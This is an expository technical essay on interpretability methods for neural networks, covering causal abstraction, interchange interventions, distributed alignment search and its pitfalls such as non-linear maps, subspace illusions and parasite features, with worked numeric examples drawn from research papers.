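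Adding the antonym vector to the hidden state at the end of a prompt with no examples often made the model give an antonym. The vector also worked in prompts formatted differently from those used to derive it. Like the "get the capital" vector of Merullo and colleagues, it doesn't contain the answers.

A function vector might encode only a set of words. Todd and colleagues multiplied the vectors by the unembedding matrix, and for some tasks the top tokens fit the task, such as names of capitals when the task was to name a country's capital. Such a vector could work simply by making every capital city more likely.

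To test this, they built new vectors that matched each original's scores on its top 100 tokens. If the words accounted for the effect, the copies should have worked about as well. On most tasks they did much worse, and even copies that matched the scores of the whole vocabulary usually fell short of the originals. The original vectors must therefore contain something that later layers use but that doesn't affect the token scores from the unembedding matrix. The test amounts to a logit lens, though, so a better lens might still find more words in the original vectors.

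## Causal abstraction: testing for internal variables by swapping states

The Othello researchers could compute the legal moves on an altered board, so they knew what the model should do after each intervention. Causal abstraction extends this test to tasks that have no board. Researchers write a short algorithm that might explain how a network does a task. They then change one step of the algorithm and the matching part of the network in the same way, and compare the outputs. If the outputs agree over many changes, that part of the network plays the role of that step.

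Many of these steps are relations between parts of a text, such as whether a price is above a limit. A token embedding can't encode them, just as it can't encode who bit whom.

### The definitions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* using a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. They hypothesize that the network first computes x + y and then adds z.

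A **causal model** is a set of variables, with a rule for each variable that computes its value from the others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write it as

M = (Σ, {F_X})

where Σ lists the variables with their possible values, and F_X is the rule for the variable X. The algorithm for the sum has the inputs x, y and z, an intermediate variable S = x + y, and the output S + z. The network is a causal model too. Its variables are all the individual numbers it computes, and its weights determine the rules. Below, H (for high-level) is the algorithm and L (for low-level) is the network.

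An **alignment map** states which part of the network stands for which variable of the algorithm. It is a pair

⟨Π, π⟩

where Π_X is the set of numbers in the network that stand for X, and π_X converts the values of those numbers into a value of X. The map can leave some of the network's numbers out. Together, the functions π_X give a function τ that translates a state of the whole network into a state of the algorithm.

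An **interchange intervention** takes the value of a variable from a run on one input and puts it into a run on another. The researcher runs the model on a source input s and records the value of X. The model then runs on a base input b, with X held at the recorded value instead of following its usual rule. The output is

M_{X←s}(b)

Causal tracing also moves saved states between runs, but it only measures how much this restores the probability of the original answer. An interchange intervention usually tests whether the model produces a new answer that the algorithm predicts in advance.

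The algorithm is a **constructive abstraction** of the network if it correctly predicts the result of every intervention that the alignment map can translate:

τ(L_i(x)) = H_{τ(i)}(τ(x)) for every input x and every such intervention i

On the left, the researcher changes the network, lets it finish running and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the input and the change, then runs the algorithm. The two outcomes must match.

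Large networks almost never meet this standard exactly, so researchers report the **interchange intervention accuracy**, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With n inputs and one variable X, it is

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ_b Σ_s 1[τ(L_{Π_X←s}(b)) = H_{X←s}(b)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and this becomes ordinary accuracy on the task.

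### What each possible sum would mean

On the base (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On the source (4, 5, 6), the variable S = x + y is 9, so swapping it into the algorithm's base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network state that researchers move from the source run to the base run also holds x + y, the network should output 12 too. If the state holds something else, the swap should produce a different output. The last column repeats the calculation with (4, 6, 8) as the source.

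| What the moved state holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| y only | 9 | 10 |
| z only | 9 | 11 |
| x + z | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |

An output of 6 would mean that the researchers had looked in the wrong place, and 15 that the state already includes z. But 12 alone wouldn't confirm the hypothesis. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of the base's numbers gives 12. With (4, 6, 8) as the source, every row has a different output. A complete test would pair each of the 1,000 possible inputs as base with each as source, for a total of a million swaps.

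Even with a million correct outputs, this test can't distinguish a state that holds the sum of x and y from one that holds x and y separately, with the addition done in a later layer. To tell the two apart, researchers have to swap smaller parts of the state. If one part carries x by itself, swapping only that part gives 9.

The same example shows what we can learn from a swap but not from a probe. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with three hidden numbers. The first is x + y, the second is z, and the third is another copy of x + y. The output is the sum of the first two, so the third has no effect. A probe recovers x + y perfectly from either copy, but swapping the first copy changes the output from 6 to 12, while swapping the other leaves it at 6.

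The embedding of the digit 1 is the same in 1 + 2 and in 1 + 5, so it can't contain either sum.

### Comparing phrases across two sentences

Geiger and colleagues then applied the method to natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their sentences came from templates with many quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". On the hardest version of the test, a BERT model scored 88.5% and a recurrent network, an older kind of model, scored 46.3%.

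The hypothesised algorithm works out how the two sentences' nouns relate and how their adjectives relate, combines these into a relation between the noun phrases, and continues up to the whole sentences. The researchers tested one intermediate relation at a time. They took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network had labelled correctly and ran all one million swaps between these pairs at each candidate location in the network.

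They didn't expect complete agreement, so they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the output the algorithm predicted. In BERT, these groups contained what the paper calls a significant number of examples for almost every relation. In the recurrent network, they were much smaller.

The relation between the two sentences' objects was easiest to find in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object. This relation depends on four words, two in each sentence, so BERT must have gathered information from the other positions. Probes detected the relation at nearly every location the researchers tried, whereas swaps worked at only a few.

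There are two reasons to discount this result somewhat. First, the researchers picked the groups because their members agreed with the algorithm, so the groups don't show how often the algorithm is right overall. Second, BERT was trained on the correct relation for each pair of matching phrases as well as on the labels for whole sentences. Without those extra labels, its score fell from 88.5% to 54.5%. So the experiment is evidence that BERT can adopt this structure when it is trained on the steps, but not that it would discover them from sentence labels alone.

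### Learning which directions to swap

These swaps each replaced a whole hidden state. Testing for two variables in the same hidden state requires swapping only part of it, and the obvious parts to swap are individual neurons (here, the single numbers in the vector). But a neuron often has several meanings, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that two variables can be mixed across just two neurons.

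A small network receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and must output "true" only if both are true. It rotates the input vector by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, adds them, and subtracts 1.8. A positive result means "true". If the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true), replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the output to "true".

| Run | Hidden numbers | Result | Output |
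|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 and 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source | 0.60 and 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base with the source's first neuron | 0.60 and 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base with the source's first input, swapped after turning back | 0.60 and 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Swapping the first neuron fails because each neuron mixes both inputs. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees makes the first value equal to the first input. The researcher can then swap that value, rotate the result forward again, and run the rest of the network.

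In this example the right angle is known in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds the rotation by training:

1. The researcher chooses a hidden state, a variable of the algorithm, and the number k of dimensions that the variable may take up.
2. The network runs on a base and a source.
3. A rotation matrix R turns both hidden states. The first k numbers of the turned source replace those of the turned base, and the inverse of R turns the result back.
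4. The network finishes its run from this mixed state.
5. The algorithm performs the matching swap, and its output serves as the correct answer.
6. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the network's output closer to that answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

For one source, the mixed state is

h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b), with P = RᵀDR

where h_b and h_s are the hidden states on the base and the source, and D is a matrix that keeps the first k numbers and sets the others to zero. P picks out a k-dimensional subspace of the hidden state. Within this subspace the mixed state matches the source, and everywhere else it matches the base.

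DAS can find variables spread over many neurons because each number in the rotated state is a weighted sum of all the neurons' activations. A search through groups of neurons could test only subspaces that line up with the neurons, and a large network has far too many groups to try. DAS instead uses gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights at once.

The correct answers in step 5 are often outputs that the network wouldn't give on either input by itself. A rotation is also a limited tool, because it keeps all lengths and angles and so can't compute a sum or a comparison on the network's behalf. (More flexible maps can, which weakens what a match shows.)

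### An equality without the objects

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a puzzle from psychology. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if the two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal:

(w = x) = (y = z)

So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm computes the two equalities, then compares them. If the base is (A, A, B, B) and the left equality comes from (A, B, C, C), the algorithm compares "unequal" with "equal" and outputs "false".

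The network was a small feed-forward one with three layers, which solved the task perfectly. Each object was a random vector, and the test used vectors that the network had never seen. These are the best accuracies for its first layer, where guessing gives about 0.50:

| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Best groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 |
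| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |

With neurons alone, the researchers would have concluded that the network doesn't follow the natural algorithm very closely.

They also checked whether the subspace for the left equality actually stored the two objects side by side, as x and y might be in the addition example. They trained a second rotation to find the first object inside that subspace, and it reached only 0.51. The subspace therefore seems to encode whether the two objects are equal, but not which objects they are. The input vectors, which serve as embeddings here, can't encode this equality because a random vector carries no information about whether the next one is the same.

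The same check gave a different result for a BERT model. The task was again entailment, but the two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Someone who talks in a taxi also talks in a car, so the first sentence entails the second. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, since people who aren't playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether there is negation. In layer 9, DAS found subspaces for both with an accuracy of 1.00.

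But a second rotation split the supposed entailment variable into the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. BERT had stored "taxi" and "car" next to each other and presumably computed the relation later. The embeddings of the two words do supply this information, but the hidden state was at a special classification token with the same embedding in every input, so attention must have brought the words there. The accuracy of 1.00 was correct, but it suggested the wrong description of what the state contained.

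In these experiments, the researchers measured accuracy on the same examples they used to learn the rotations, so DAS could have overfitted. To test for this, they applied it to networks with random weights, which answer at chance. DAS did not improve accuracy in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. Language models have very wide hidden states, so a good score on the training examples needs further support.

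### Checking a price against two limits

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues provided some of that support by studying Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if an item costs between, for example, $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. Their version of DAS, called Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions a variable needs. After the rotation, direction i takes part in the swap with the weight

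σ((i − a)/β) × σ((c − i)/β)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a and c are boundaries that training can move. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. As β shrinks during training, the weights approach exactly 0 or 1. Where the method found a variable, it needed 5–10% of the hidden state, or about 200 to 400 of 4,096 dimensions.

| Intermediate variable | Best accuracy | With a random rotation |
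|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? (two variables) | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The boundary checks score 0.36 to 0.40 above a random rotation, while the other two algorithms score only 0.10 to 0.12 above it. The top score is higher than Alpaca's accuracy on the task because a swap sometimes moves the model out of a state that would have led to a mistake.

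Suppose the base gives limits of 5.00 and 9.00 and a price of 4.00, so the answer is no. In the source, the limits are 1.00 and 4.00 and the price is 3.00. If the swapped subspace holds whether the price is above the lower limit, the answer should change to yes, because the model now treats 4.00 as above 5.00, and 4.00 is already below 9.00. If the subspace holds the price instead, the answer should stay no, because 3.00 is also below 5.00.

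A digit in the price has the same embedding whatever the limits are, so Alpaca has to compare the price with numbers from earlier in the prompt. The swaps worked best in about layer 10, at a position shortly after the price, and then again at the last token before the answer. They worked much less well at the positions in between, which suggests that the model copies the result to that last token.

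Wu and colleagues then tested whether the same directions worked in new settings. They learned a rotation on prompts with limits of 5.49 and 8.49, where its accuracy was 0.94. When they applied it to prompts with limits of 2.51 and 5.51, its accuracy was 0.95. The directions can't simply hold particular prices, or they would have failed with the new limits. Rotations learned on the original prompts also reached 0.83 both when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False" and when unrelated text came before the instruction.

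These tests also distinguish Alpaca from a network with random weights. On a random LLaMA, the method reached an accuracy of at most 0.69, hardly better than the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. It could even make the random network choose between "dog" and "give", but its accuracy fell to zero in every new setting.

The negative results are less certain than the positive ones. Wu and colleagues point out that a rotation could miss a variable the network stores in a very non-linear way, and that they only tested algorithms they had thought of. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the accuracy for the two boundary checks was still 0.71. That fits a model that usually makes the checks but sometimes goes wrong afterwards. Their algorithm can't explain Alpaca's errors because it never makes mistakes.

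### One attribute at a time

A boundary check has two possible values and serves one task. Facts about an entity are harder to separate, because a model that encodes Paris's country also encodes its continent, language and approximate location. Jing Huang and colleagues (2024) built the RAVEL benchmark to test whether methods can separate such attributes in hidden states. For example, a test might replace the part of the state for "Paris" that supposedly encodes its country with the same part of the state for "Tokyo". The model should then give Japan as the country of Paris, but still place the city in Europe.

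RAVEL combines two scores, one for how often the chosen attribute changes as intended and one for how often the other attributes stay the same. Both are necessary because replacing the whole hidden state would change the country every time, but it would also change everything else. Ordinary DAS is trained only to make the intended change. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced a version that is also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged, and in Llama-2-7B it outperformed all the other methods they compared.

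These subspaces encode an attribute of one entity, such as a city's country. The argument about embeddings is weaker here than for the boundary check, because if "Paris" is a single token, its embedding could in principle contain "France". A successful swap in a later layer doesn't exclude this. The benchmark also includes Nobel laureates, whose names usually span several tokens. "Marie Curie" and "Pierre Curie" end in the same token, so the embedding at that position can't determine the year of birth.

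In Ye and colleagues' study, raw neurons and sparse autoencoders nearly always failed the fact-editing test, which is based on RAVEL. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, produced similar results. It covers four tasks and five models. One half scores methods for finding which components matter for a task, and the other half scores methods for finding a given causal variable in a hidden state. In the second half, DAS performed best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons.

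DAS has an advantage in such a comparison because, unlike a sparse autoencoder, it trains on examples of the swaps it has to perform. The MIB result therefore shows that DAS is better for testing an existing hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder may still be useful for coming up with one.

DAS users must also choose a layer and token position, or try many of them. *HyperDAS* (2025), by Jiuding Sun and colleagues, trains a second network to find the position and build the subspace, and it improved on earlier RAVEL results in Llama-3-8B. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such a powerful method could add information to the model instead of finding what is there, and they took steps to limit this risk.

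### A pointer to who filled the cup

The clearest example of content that no embedding could hold comes from *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025). The paper tests models on short stories in which two characters each do something to an object. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

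A model reads the story before it knows what the question will be. Their hypothesis is that it labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, and later uses these labels to find the answer in two steps:

1. At the word "coffee", the model stores the labels of Carla and the cup together with the label of the drink, which is "second". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model looks for the position with matching labels and retrieves "second".
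2. The model then uses "second" to find the drink with that label, and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each step a lookback. It uses two copies of the same information, a pointer at the later token and an address at the earlier one. Attention matches the two and brings back the payload, which is whatever the model has stored next to the address. In the second step, the pointer and address are the label "second" and the payload is "coffee".

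To test this, they used a source story that reverses the order of the characters and objects and has new drinks. Now Carla fills her cup first, with tea. They took the hidden state at the colon that ends the source prompt and put it in the same place in the original prompt. Depending on what that state holds, the algorithm predicts different answers about the original story:

| What the moved state holds | Predicted answer |
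|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Coffee |
| The label "first" | Beer |
| The word "tea" | Tea |

Moving the state from any layer between 34 and 52 consistently made the model answer "beer". Moving it from layers after 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 test cases. "Beer" isn't the right answer to either prompt. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce it so reliably, and a state that already held the answer would have produced "tea". The model seems to hold a reference to a drink at that position up to about layer 52, then replace it with the drink's name a few layers later.

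The colon has the same embedding in both prompts, so the embedding can't have changed the answer. The embedding of "beer" doesn't contain the label either, because beer comes first in one story and could come second in another. A lens would also have trouble showing the label as it is, since the state refers to beer in one story and to tea in the other.

Swapping states at the drinks supported the first step of the algorithm. When the researchers exchanged the labels stored there in layers 33 to 38, the model retrieved the other drink. They got the same results for the second step when they swapped only a selected subspace instead of the whole hidden state.

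It is less clear whether this amounts to tracking beliefs. In these stories neither character sees what the other does, so Carla believes her cup contains what she put into it. A model could answer using only a record of who filled which cup with what. In other stories, where the text states whether one character can see the other, Prakash and colleagues found a further lookback that brings in information about the observed character. This is closer to what people mean by tracking a belief.

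The swap experiments used only stories that the model had answered correctly. All the stories came from templates with two characters, so the labels "first" and "second" were enough. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), by Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, tested nine models on longer lists of paired items, such as people and the foods they love. References by position became unreliable for items in the middle of a list. The models then also relied on the paired word itself ("the one who loves pie") and on a direct pointer to the answer. An algorithm that combined all three predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

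## What a causal match shows about encoding

How often a network and an algorithm respond to swaps in the same way depends partly on the alignment map, which specifies what part of the network's state stands for each of the algorithm's variables. A 95% match therefore doesn't by itself show that the network encodes those variables. DAS uses rotations as its maps, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists under fairly weak assumptions, so the existence of such a match is no evidence about how the network works.

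### A perfect match for any algorithm

The theorem has five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
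- The network already solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets the second condition, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third condition can fail when the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, but this seems to be rare in practice. The last condition limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the right answers, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network that does addition can be matched to a procedure for multiplying.

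A lookup table shows how the proof works. Suppose a network adds two numbers, x and y, each of which is 1 or 2. There are four inputs, and the map gives their hidden states the codes aa, bb, cc and dd, where the letters stand for numbers:

| Input | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 2 + 1 | 2 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | aa | bb | cc | dd |

The first letter stands for the algorithm's variable and the second for everything else. Either letter alone identifies the input, so one can look up the value of any variable from the first letter.

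A swap takes the first letter from the source and the second from the base. This gives a mixed code such as cb, which no input produces by itself. The map has to turn the mixed code back into a hidden state, and its designer can pick any unused state that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

Two different algorithms can then match the same network. One copies x and later adds y. The other checks whether x and y differ, and outputs 3 if they do and 2x if they don't.

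| Base | Source | Mixed code | Output required by the copying algorithm | Output required by the comparing algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 2 + 1 | cb | 4 | 3 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 | da | 3 | 2 |
| 1 + 2 | 2 + 2 | db | 4 | 2 |

There are 12 mixed codes and infinitely many unused hidden states, so the designer can complete the table for either algorithm. Both algorithms then score 100% on the same weights. The map supplies everything in the match except the distinct states and a way to reach each output, which come from the network.

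The same construction would work on the token embeddings. Their full sequence identifies the text, so an unrestricted map could match "who filled the cup" to them before any layer has run. A perfect match of this kind therefore can't show that the hidden states encode a variable that the embeddings don't.

### Matching networks that can't do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test whether they could find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network whose size they could adjust.

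One of their tasks was indirect object identification. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it outputs the other name. The researchers tried to match it to four Pythia models, which are open language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task. But with the non-linear map, the algorithm matched all four with 100% accuracy before training, when their weights were still random.

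A model with random weights can't be using this algorithm. The theorem also doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A likely explanation is that the accuracy counts only runs with a swap, not the model's ordinary answers. In runs with a swap, the map can send each mixed state to a hidden state that produces the right name.

On the puzzle about two pairs of objects, the most complex non-linear map scored over 80% in a small network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing. In the trained network, accuracy for the two equalities fell substantially in the third layer with rotations, but was close to perfect in all three layers with the non-linear map. A claim that a network holds a variable mainly in its early layers can therefore depend on the type of map.

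The maps could be simpler once the network had learned the task. The largest Pythia model started to learn indirect object identification at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training. Rotations came close to a match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

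This suggests judging a match by how simple the map can be, because the more the network computes, the less the map has to. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. Researchers also never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

One algorithm for the equality puzzle stores the identity of the first object, and its accuracy stayed at about 50% even with a ten-layer map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small, because the hidden states seem to contain the object's identity. In their philosophical paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues take such difficulties as a sign that the theorem's maps are hard to learn. That is true for this algorithm, but the results for random networks show that some meaningless matches are easy to learn.

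### Restricting the map to linear functions

A linear map can't work as a lookup table, because it has to apply the same weighted sums to every hidden state. There is also reason to expect linear codes in a transformer, since each layer starts by multiplying its (normalised) input by weight matrices and can therefore easily read information that lies along a direction. However, researchers who use only linear maps will miss any variable that the network stores differently.

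In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the size of the vector along that direction. They called these "onion" representations because the positions are nested like layers.

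Suppose the sizes for positions one, two and three are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "b a b" then becomes 1.01 along the direction for b and 0.1 along the direction for a. To swap only the third symbol, a map would have to move the 0.01 that symbol contributes and leave the 1 from the first symbol in place. A linear map can't do this, because both lie along the same direction and it changes them in the same proportion. DAS would therefore fail to isolate the third symbol, even though the network stores and uses it.

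In those experiments, only the smallest networks relied entirely on this code, while larger ones also had linear representations. Geiger and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model.

The most familiar curved codes don't contradict this. The circle of weekdays, the helix of numbers and Claude's curve for line position each lie within a few dimensions, so a linear swap can move all of those dimensions together. Othello-GPT's encoding of the board seemed non-linear until researchers relabelled the discs, and Othello-GPT is not a large language model.

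The carry in two-digit addition is a better candidate. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but rotations fail to find a variable for whether to carry a one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a match with a slightly more flexible linear map, but they argue in *Parasite Features* that it is spurious. If they are right, Llama may store the carry non-linearly or add without a separate carry variable.

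So the statement by Geiger and colleagues still seems to hold. But that is weak evidence that all codes are linear, because most searches for causal variables in language models have used linear methods, which can't find a counterexample.

### New inputs and better explanations

Another way to rule out a lookup table is to test a map on new inputs. In the experiment on indirect objects, Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on sentences with one set of names. It did well on new sentences with those names, but its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. An ordinary held-out test set therefore isn't enough, and the new inputs have to differ in a way that would make the suspected shortcut fail.

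By this standard, the evidence from Alpaca is stronger than its accuracy alone suggests, because the same rotation worked for new price limits. Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which causal variables helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. A variant might, for example, give the price in Turkish lira. A model tends to answer correctly if it fits the new input into the algorithm it already uses.

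Geiger and colleagues make prediction central to their reply to the theorem. They connect the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical object implements almost any program. They accept that a match under any map is implementation in a minimal sense, since it shows exactly how to control the network, but they deny that every such match explains what the network does.

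They illustrate this with a circuit for the equality puzzle. One part, D₁, computes whether the left pair is equal. Another part, D₂, computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. No part computes whether the right pair is equal, but one can work this out from the other two:

right pair equal = (D₁ = D₂)

For instance, if the left pair is equal and the answer is "true", the right pair must be equal too. A reversible map can therefore turn this circuit into the natural algorithm, which computes both equalities and compares them. But to change the left equality alone, a researcher has to replace the function that computes D₂. The circuit implements the natural algorithm in the minimal sense, but few people would say it works that way.

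Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation also predicts what a system will do with new inputs and after further training, and that a map with little connection to how the system works is unlikely to help. This seems right to me, but the drawback is that whether a network encodes "the right pair is equal" then depends partly on what one wants to explain, and we can't determine it from the accuracy on a fixed set of swaps.

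### Subspace illusions

Even a linear map can give a misleading result. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that can occur when researchers swap only part of a hidden state. In this illusion, the swapped part combines two directions. One varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the other, a "dormant" direction, could affect the output but doesn't vary with the input.

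A tiny network illustrates this. For an input x, its hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second would affect it if changed, but it is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third. In the table, x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source.

| What the swap replaces | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
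| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First number | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second number | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third number | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Direction halfway between the first and second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The swap in the last row gives exactly the source's output, although it doesn't change the number that the network uses. The first number differs between the two inputs, and the swap transfers half of that difference to the dormant number, where it affects the output. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that this direction encodes x.

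Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that using an inactive direction doesn't make a swap illegitimate. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues reasoned that a direction one layer really uses to store a variable may lie partly in directions that later layers don't use.

For example, suppose a layer stores x twice, as (x, x), and the next layer reads only the second number. The first layer encodes x along the direction (1, 1), so a swap along that direction also changes the unused first number. If we rejected every swap that changes an unused number, we would reject swaps along the direction the network uses to encode x.

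When nobody intervenes, the number that the swap uses to change the output is always zero in the network with the illusion, but in the example with two copies of x, it varies with the input and determines the answer. Makelov and colleagues are therefore right that a successful swap isn't enough to show encoding, and Wu and colleagues are right that the presence of an inactive direction doesn't rule it out. One has to check whether the active part of the direction also carries the information during normal runs.

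### Linking two real but unrelated directions

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a false match can occur without a dormant direction. Their main example is a made-up grammar rule in which "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A model that knows English will represent both the subject's gender and whether the verb should be plural, but it shouldn't use the gender to choose the verb form.

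Suppose a hidden state stores these as two numbers. Gender is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model prefers a plural verb if the second number is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so the second number is −1 in both sentences. An invertible linear map can describe the same state with two different coordinates:

gender, and number − 1.5 × gender

For the "man" sentence, the gender coordinate is −1 and the other coordinate is 0.5. The researcher replaces only the gender coordinate with its value from the "woman" sentence. Keeping the other coordinate at 0.5 requires raising the second number from −1 to 2. The model then prefers "are", as the made-up rule predicts, but the link between gender and verb exists only in the map.

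A rotation is less able to produce a false match. In the same example, a swap along any single direction can raise the second number by at most 1, which takes it to zero and leaves the model's output undecided. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce false matches, but under stricter conditions.

The test on Pythia-1B used a rotation followed by a linear map of only two dimensions. The swaps strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, while rotations alone had a weaker effect. No researcher would believe in such a rule, so this match does little harm. A match with the carry in an addition problem is more worrying, because a model might plausibly use that variable.

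Three results suggest that the match for the carry is false as well:

- The researchers moved hidden states around the two dimensions that the map had found. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten along the other. When they applied the same kind of map to ordinary agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs.
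- Removing the two dimensions lowered Llama's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%.
- The same method could link the carry to changes in the answer other than ten, which no correct rule for carrying would produce.

The small loss of accuracy isn't decisive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The concept of a parasite feature is also incomplete. It requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model's normal operation, but Sutter and colleagues give only sufficient conditions for this independence, not a full definition.

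Testing on new inputs may not reveal this kind of error. The directions for gender and number are both real, so they should also work for nouns that weren't used to fit the map. The false matches persisted on separate test sets.

### States that the network doesn't normally reach

All these false matches depend on putting the network into a state it wouldn't reach from the input in question. The theorem's proof does this by sending mixed codes to hidden states that no input produces. In the tiny network, the swap sets the dormant number to 2, although that number is 0 for every input.

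Grant and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent representations and distinguish harmless from harmful ones. In Sutter and colleagues' account of that work, a change is harmless if it affects only directions that later layers don't use, and harmful if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Comparing the states after a swap with ordinary hidden states can therefore provide a warning. But the comparison could miss a parasite feature, because the model may also reach the altered state from other inputs, such as sentences with plural subjects.

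An unusual state isn't always a problem, as the impossible boards in the Othello experiments show. The risk is greatest when the map was trained to produce the desired output.

Swapping a whole hidden state avoids part of this risk. In the story about the cup, the state at the colon was copied unchanged from another run of the model, so no learned map could have created a link inside it. But the combination of that state with the rest of the story may still have been new to the model.

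### Several correct descriptions

More than one description can pass every test, even when no swap is misleading. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the same network and algorithm can have more than one alignment map between them.

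*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Locating the variables requires an alignment that assigns a separate block of the network's variables to each of the algorithm's, and more than one assignment may work.

A rotation alone can create this ambiguity. Suppose a hidden state contains x and y as two separate numbers, and the next layer adds them. The base is (1, 2) and the source is (4, 6).

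| Algorithm | What the swap replaces | Predicted output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep x and y, then add them | x | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 |
| Add first, then pass on the sum | x + y | 10 | 10 |

The second swap works because rotating the state by 45 degrees gives (x + y)/√2 as one of its two coordinates. Both algorithms match on every pair of inputs, but the addition has already happened in only one of them.

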